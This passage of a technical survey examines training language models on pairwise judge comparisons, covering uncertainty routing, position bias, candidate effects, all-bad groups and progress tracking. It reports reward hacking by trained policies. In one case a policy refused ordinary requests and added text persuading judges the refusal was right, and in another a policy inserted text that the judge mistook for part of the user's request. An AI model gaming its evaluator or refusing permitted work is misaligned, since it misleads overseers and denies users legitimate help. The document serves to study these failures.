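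With those settings, and leaving aside the first factor, an answer only 0.15 standard deviations above average reaches the cap, while one equally far below average gets a weight of 0.05. The policy therefore imitates nearly all the better answers equally and ignores nearly all the worse ones, so the scores act almost like a yes-or-no signal. Running the same method on win rates from Qwen2-72B would show whether it needs scores.

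### Calling a strong judge only for uncertain pairs

An evaluator's strength can matter far more than whether it scores answers or compares them. RM-Bench is a set of answer pairs in which the better answer is known, and its hard part tests whether an evaluator can recognize the better content when style favours the worse answer. Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025) report in *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain* that an 8-billion-parameter reward model, which scores answers, was right on 46.6% of these hard pairs. Their own preference model of the same size, which compares answers, was right on 44.9%. The large reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, prompted to compare the answers, reached 78.9%. The two small models had different training data, but neither did better than chance.

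DeepSeek-R1 is too slow to judge every pair during training, so Xu and colleagues use it only for pairs where their preference model is uncertain. The preference model estimates the difference in reward between two answers, along with an uncertainty that grows as the pair looks less like its training data. If the uncertainty is above a chosen level, DeepSeek-R1 picks a winner or declares a tie. The algorithm converts a win into a large fixed reward difference and a tie into zero. An answer's advantage is its average difference from the other three answers in its group.

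On all of RM-Bench, the preference model alone was right 68.0% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 alone 88.1%. Sending the most uncertain 44% of pairs to DeepSeek-R1 raised accuracy to 81.9%, compared with 77.1% when the same number of pairs was chosen at random. Judging took 3,007 seconds when DeepSeek-R1 received the uncertain pairs, 2,615 when it received random pairs, and 5,642 when it judged every pair.

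The effect on trained policies was smaller. The table gives win rates on two benchmarks for a policy based on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with the second adjusted for length:

| Pairs sent to DeepSeek-R1 | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.1% | 25.4% |
| 6.6%, most uncertain | 28.9% | 26.3% |
| 6.4%, random | 26.5% | 25.7% |
| 18.3%, most uncertain | 29.8% | 26.5% |
| 17.5%, random | 28.5% | 26.0% |

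Choosing pairs by uncertainty did better than choosing them at random in both cases. But sending a random 6.4% of pairs to DeepSeek-R1 lowered the Arena-Hard result by 1.6 points, even though DeepSeek-R1 is the better judge. If that drop is due to chance, the gaps of 1.3 and 2.4 points between uncertain and random pairs may be too.

Both evaluators compare pairs, so the experiment doesn't test whether comparing works better than scoring. Xu and colleagues justify using a preference model by noting that the level of a reward model's scores is arbitrary, so two reward models can give different scores to every response and still imply the same preferences. Differences between scores avoid this problem, and Asghari and colleagues found uncertain pairs with an ensemble built on a reward model. The same routing should therefore work with an evaluator that scores, as long as the algorithm measures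 uncertainty about the differences between scores.

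## How can training on comparisons go wrong?

Training on comparisons reinforces whichever answer wins, even if it won because it contains text aimed at the judge or because the other answers were even worse. If the policy's answers are compared only with each other, its win rate doesn't reveal either problem.

### Outputs written for the judge

*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, a March 2026 paper from Meta and Yale, tested how policies exploit judges. The team treated gpt-oss-120b, a large model, as the source of true preferences and used its labels on about 164,000 examples to train smaller Qwen3 judges, with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters. Some judges answered immediately, while others were trained on gpt-oss-120b's reasoning and reasoned before answering. The team then used GRPO to train policies on the judges' rewards, and gpt-oss-120b evaluated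 the policies on 1,000 new prompts.

Most of the experiments used judges that score one answer at a time. Policies trained with the immediate judges eventually got almost the maximum score from their own judge, while their scores from gpt-oss-120b fell. Larger judges only delayed this, and neither a KL penalty nor a list of criteria for each prompt prevented it. With the larger reasoning judges, the policies' scores from gpt-oss-120b kept rising. But one such policy had learned to refuse ordinary requests and to add text that persuaded judges the refusal was right. It did this consistently in the 100 or so outputs the team read.

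The problem was hard to predict from the judges' accuracy. The 14-billion-parameter immediate judge and the 8-billion-parameter reasoning judge agreed with gpt-oss-120b almost equally well (87.8 and 89.3, where 100 is perfect agreement).

Judges that compare answers led to the same pattern. The team trained two 8-billion-parameter judges to pick the better of two answers, and used win rates within each group as rewards. The immediate judge was right on 90.0% of test pairs and the reasoning judge on 94.8%. Training with the immediate judge again produced severe reward hacking. The policy trained with the reasoning judge, a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, did extremely well on Arena-Hard-V2, a benchmark on which GPT-4.1 compares each answer with a baseline model's:

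| Model | Creative writing | Hard prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained with a scoring judge | 89.6% | 39.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained with a pairwise judge | 90.8% | 86.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 85.2% | 55.9% |
| OpenAI's o3 | 92.4% | 86.8% |

The small Llama model's outputs included text that GPT-4.1 tended to mistake for part of the user's request, so the other answer seemed to have ignored some of the instructions. The model had not become as capable as o3. Such text can mislead only a judge that reads both answers together. This may explain much of the gap between the two Llama policies on hard prompts, although the scoring judge was also smaller, with 4 billion parameters.

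Training with a pairwise judge took about six times as long as training with a scoring judge on the same hardware, so the team didn't run larger experiments.

The team rewrote gpt-oss-120b's prompt several times, but it still didn't recognise the pattern. They suggest training judges on adversarial outputs, updating the judges' prompts as new tricks appear, and combining several judges, but they didn't test these ideas. Training on comparisons doesn't always make reward hacking worse. In the *Writing-Zero* experiments, it led to much less self-praise than training with a reward model did.

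### Verdicts that depend on the order

Pairwise judges can very strongly favour answers in one position. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports an extreme case, in which the pairwise judge RRM-7B scored 75.8 on a test of instruction following with the answers in their original order and 29.6 when every pair was reversed.

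*One Worse Image Flips the Winner*, a November 2026 study of image judges, shows how a judge's bias toward the image it sees first affects rewards. In one experiment, an 8-billion-parameter Qwen judge compared every pair in a group of eight images, always seeing the lower-numbered image first. The image shown first won 62.5% of the comparisons. The average reward therefore fell from 0.625 for image 1 to 0.376 for image 8, although the numbering had nothing to do with quality. These errors average out over many prompts, so they act as noise.

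When the judge is asked about a pair in both orders, its two answers still have to be combined. Suppose the log-odds in favour of image A are +0.9 when the judge sees A first and −0.3 when it sees A second. Swap-Pair, the method proposed in the image study, adds them to get +0.6, so A wins. Counting each answer as one vote gives a tie. With the Qwen judge, 45% of the pairs of highly ranked images in one dataset tied when votes were counted, so this method discards a lot of information. But adding log-odds requires meaningful probabilities, and *RRC* warns that these probabilities often collapse towards 0 or 1 when a judge reasons before answering.

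*Aspect-wise Pairwise Tournaments for Test-Time Selection* (2026) picks the winner at random when swapping the order of the two answers changes which one wins. This is fair on average, but in training it can reinforce an answer that won only by chance.

Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *ConRub-Med*, discard contradictory verdicts instead. They trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model to answer medical questions, with eight answers per question. A larger Qwen model scored each answer against about eleven criteria. Comparisons came in only when all eight answers got exactly the same final reward, which would give GRPO nothing to learn from. In that case, the larger model compared the answers in four separate pairs, in both orders. If the same answer won both times, it got an advantage of +1 and the other got −1. Otherwise, both got 0. The 847 tied groups produced 3,388 pairs:

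| Result | Pairs |
|---|---|
| No preference | 2,923 |
| Verdict changed with the order | 314 |
| Same winner in both orders | 120 |
| Unreadable output | 31 |

If the judge had seen each pair in only one order, many of the 314 unstable verdicts could have become training signals, outnumbering the 120 stable ones. The comparisons also revealed errors that did not show up in the scores. In one case, two answers to a radiation problem met all seven criteria, but one then mistakenly multiplied the correct dose rate by 3,600. The judge picked the other answer in both orders.

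The effect on the policy is harder to assess. Adding the comparisons raised the average on six medical benchmarks only from 51.5 to 51.8, but raised the average on three general benchmarks from 63.0 to 74.3. Nearly all of the larger gain came from one test of instruction following. Only 90 of 15,456 groups received a signal from the comparisons, and each version was trained once, so such a large gain could easily be due to variation between runs.

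Training can also make the judge more consistent. *MJ1* (2026) describes an image judge that is rewarded during training for staying consistent when the two responses swap places. *FairJudge* (Yang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) varies the order, length and formatting of answers in the training data, and rewards the judge when its scores agree with its comparisons. Its 8-billion-parameter judge agreed with human labels on 76.8% of a test set, up from 69.6% before training.

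### Verdicts that depend on the other candidates

Showing a judge all the candidates at once takes less work than comparing pairs, but a poor candidate can then change the judge's choice among the good ones. The image study measured this by showing judges three good images per prompt plus one that the judge considered worse than the top two, and it tried up to fifty such added images for each prompt. The added image almost never won, but the winner changed with the choice of added image for 34% to 46% of prompts, depending on the judge. To measure the judges' ordinary noise, the study also tried fifty nearly identical copies of one bad image, and the winner changed for only 9% to 18% of prompts. The difference was between 22 and 31 percentage points for each of the five judges.

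This matters for training because a group of sampled outputs usually includes some bad ones. The order of the outputs also affects the judge's comparisons. Shuffling groups of eight images changed the Qwen judge's first choice in 62.5% of the groups. In 89%, at least one image's advantage changed sign, so training would have discouraged an image it would otherwise have reinforced, or the reverse.

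Swap-Pair shows the judge only two images at a time, so a third can't affect a verdict. In training, each image's reward is its Copeland score, the tally of its wins and ties. When Swap-Pair has to choose a single image, it first drops any image that loses to a rival if that rival also beats everything the image beats. Adding such an image therefore never changes the winner, even when the verdicts are circular.

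The team fine-tuned the image generator Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with GRPO, changing only the reward between runs. The first five rows below use the same Qwen judge, and the last three use networks that score single images. The GenEval column gives scores on that benchmark, where the starting model scored 67.0. The other columns give the percentage of prompts for which a measure ranked the trained model's image above the starting model's.

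| Training signal | HPSv2.1 | PickScore | ImageReward | GenEval | VQAScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rating each image alone | 56.2 | 53.2 | 55.9 | 68.0 | 49.6 |
| All images at once | 55.0 | 53.1 | 57.6 | 68.1 | 48.4 |
| Pairs in one order | 62.6 | 55.4 | 59.8 | 68.3 | 50.4 |
| Pairs in both orders, counting votes | 63.2 | 56.0 | 60.6 | 68.6 | 51.3 |
| Swap-Pair | 66.4 | 57.8 | 61.9 | 69.1 | 52.6 |
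| PickScore | 68.7 | 79.3 | 59.6 | 67.5 | 49.2 |
| HPSv2.1 | 83.6 | 63.1 | 59.1 | 67.3 | 48.6 |
| UnifiedReward | 57.4 | 54.0 | 58.7 | 68.7 | 51.5 |

The policies trained on HPSv2.1 or PickScore scored higher than Swap-Pair on both of those measures. This is expected, because each policy was scored by the network it was trained on or by a similar one. Swap-Pair did best on the other three measures, which none of the policies were trained on. People also preferred its images to those from the HPSv2.1 policy in 58.1% of judgments, and to those from the PickScore policy in 56.5%.

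Among the pairwise rewards, asking about each pair in both orders and counting votes raised the HPSv2.1 result by only 0.6 points, while adding the log-odds raised it by another 3.2. People preferred Swap-Pair's images to those of the vote-counting policy 53.1% of the time, which is within the margin of error of an even split.

Swap-Pair makes 56 judge calls to compare eight images, while showing the judge all eight at once takes one call. The extra calls nearly double the time per training step, from 44 to 81 seconds, but they seem worthwhile. The policy trained by showing all images at once reached 58.6% on HPSv2.1 after 600 steps and 7.3 hours of processor time, which is less than Swap-Pair had reached after 200 steps and 4.5 hours.

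Comparing only some of the pairs would take less compute, but an output's reward would then depend on which other outputs it happened to be compared with. *Think Before You Score* (2026) gives this dependence as a reason to train image generators on single scores and to use comparisons only to train the model that produces those scores.

### When every answer is bad

Suppose a parent asks what to do about a toddler who has swallowed a button battery, which is an emergency. The policy writes four answers, all advising the parent to wait at home. A suggests calling a doctor in the morning, B suggests waiting two days, C suggests a home remedy, and D says there is nothing to worry about. If the judge ranks them in that order, best first, comparing every pair gives advantages of +1/2, +1/6, −1/6 and −1/2. Training then makes A more likely, even though following it could kill the child.

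A scorer that only marks answers as safe or unsafe would fail all four, so GRPO would make no update. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes this as the one situation in which the group average "goes blind". A judge that must always pick a winner always gives the group a signal, which is a drawback here because all four answers are unsafe.

Graded scores can cause the same problem. In *CoRPO*, Garg, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model with GRPO to assess pairs of solutions to coding and mathematics problems. Wrong assessments received a reward of −1 or −2. In one group, the average reward was −1.125, so a wrong assessment with a reward of −1 got an advantage of +0.125. In one early training batch, 18% of all assessments were wrong and had a positive advantage.

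One remedy is to subtract either the group average or a minimum acceptable reward, whichever is higher, from each output's reward. With a minimum of 0, a wrong output that would have received an advantage of +0.125 gets −1 instead. With this change, the model trained on coding problems scored slightly lower on coding (65.5% against 67.1%) but slightly higher on mathematics (61.7% against 60.2%).

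However, a threshold that doesn't depend on the sampled answers is just another baseline, so it leaves the average update unchanged. Suppose the four answers about the battery score 3, 2, 1 and 0 out of 10 and the threshold is 5. Every answer gets a negative weight, from −2 to −5. But if the policy writes only these four answers, equally often, A still becomes more likely on average, because the others have larger negative weights. The threshold does change individual updates. Sampling A no longer reinforces it, and some probability moves to answers that weren't sampled. This can also make training less stable. *From Absolute to Relative* (2026) reports that replacing the group average with a fixed baseline lowered performance on mathematics and made training unstable.

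Adding a safe answer to the group doesn't stop training from encouraging A either. If a fifth answer tells the parent to go to hospital at once, it wins all four of its comparisons, but A still wins three out of four and gets an advantage of +1/4. This can be correct, because A is better than the policy's average. Once the safe answer becomes common, A will lose most of its comparisons and training will discourage it. A policy may also need such intermediate steps, just as Yu's lunar lander had to learn from pairs of crashes. The danger is greatest when the policy never produces a safe answer or when training stops too early.

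Comparing each answer only with a fixed safe reference shows how far the policy is from an acceptable standard. But all four answers would lose to that reference, so the policy would learn nothing from them. *RRC* proposes using a small set of reference answers instead. If the references vary in quality, weak answers can still differ in how many they beat.

Keeping a reward model trained only on comparisons doesn't solve the problem, because the zero point of its scores is arbitrary for each prompt. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) questions whether comparisons imply any meaningful numerical reward beyond an ordering. To find out whether an answer is safe, someone has to judge it on its own. Liu and colleagues also needed such judgments to keep their policy above a minimum level of harmlessness.

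Evidence from medicine also supports a separate safety check. Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues (2026), in *Preferred, Not Safer*, analysed 26,804 comparisons in which clinicians chose between answers from language models and also rated each answer's harmlessness and accuracy. The model that clinicians preferred most often, GPT-OSS-120B, also failed most often on harmlessness, in 18.0% of ratings. Llama 3.3 70B was second from last in preference but failed in only 6.8%. The models did not all answer the same questions, so these rates can't be used to rank their safety. But they show that a model can rank high in preference and still fail often on safety.

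Elhassan and colleagues reversed a preference in their ranking whenever the clinician had rated the rejected answer higher for harmlessness or accuracy. A training algorithm could similarly make every unsafe answer lose to every safe one and skip groups with no safe answer. Unlike a threshold, this would change what the policy is trained to do. It would also depend heavily on the safety check, which the policy could learn to exploit.

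### Tracking progress without a fixed score

With a reward model, the average score on a fixed set of prompts shows whether the policy is getting better at what it is trained on. In self-play, the average win rate is always 1/2, so it can't show when to stop training or whether the policy is ready for release.

Researchers who evolve competing populations of programs call this the Red Queen problem, after the character in *Through the Looking-Glass* who has to run just to stay in the same place. *Long-Term Progress and Behavior Complexification in Competitive Co-Evolution* (2019) describes how to measure real progress by testing programs against opponents both from earlier generations and from separate runs. *A review of landmark articles in the field of co-evolutionary computing* (2015) gives a poker example in which researchers wrote a few simple strategies by hand and kept them unchanged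 to measure progress against.

Comparison with a fixed opponent also works for measuring a language model's progress. The team from Meta and Yale rewarded answers for beating other answers in their group, but tracked progress by comparing the policy with GPT-4o. A fixed opponent becomes less informative once the policy beats it nearly every time, so it helps to have several of different strengths. Testing each version only against the previous one is not enough, because if preferences are circular, every version can beat the one before it without any overall improvement.

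Fixed opponents don't protect against a judge that can be fooled. A rising win rate against GPT-4o may only mean that the policy has found a better way to influence the judge, which is why the evaluator should be different from the judge used in training. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, used school mathematics problems, whose correct answers are known. Judges of three sizes each trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen policy by scoring single solutions without seeing the correct answer. In a fourth version, the reward came from the correct answers. The table shows results on 200 new problems before training and after 150 steps:

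| Source of reward | Solutions accepted by the judge | Solutions actually correct |
|---|---|---|
| Judge, 1.5 billion parameters | 78% → 99% | 61% → 43% |
| Judge, 3 billion parameters | 69% → 90% | 61% → 59% |
| Judge, 7 billion parameters | 66% → 78% | 61% → 61% |
| Correct answers | – | 61% → 65% |

All three judges accepted more and more solutions, but none of the three policies solved more problems. The damage was smaller with a larger judge. Without the correct answers to check the solutions against, all three runs would have looked successful.

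Most prompts have no correct answer to check against, so the held-out evaluator is usually another language model. In the Meta and Yale experiments, gpt-oss-120b detected reward hacking by policies trained with judges that answered immediately. But it missed reward hacking by policies trained with reasoning judges, which had learned from gpt-oss-120b's own reasoning. GPT-4.1, which was not used in training, missed it too. The team discovered these policies' trick only by reading their outputs.
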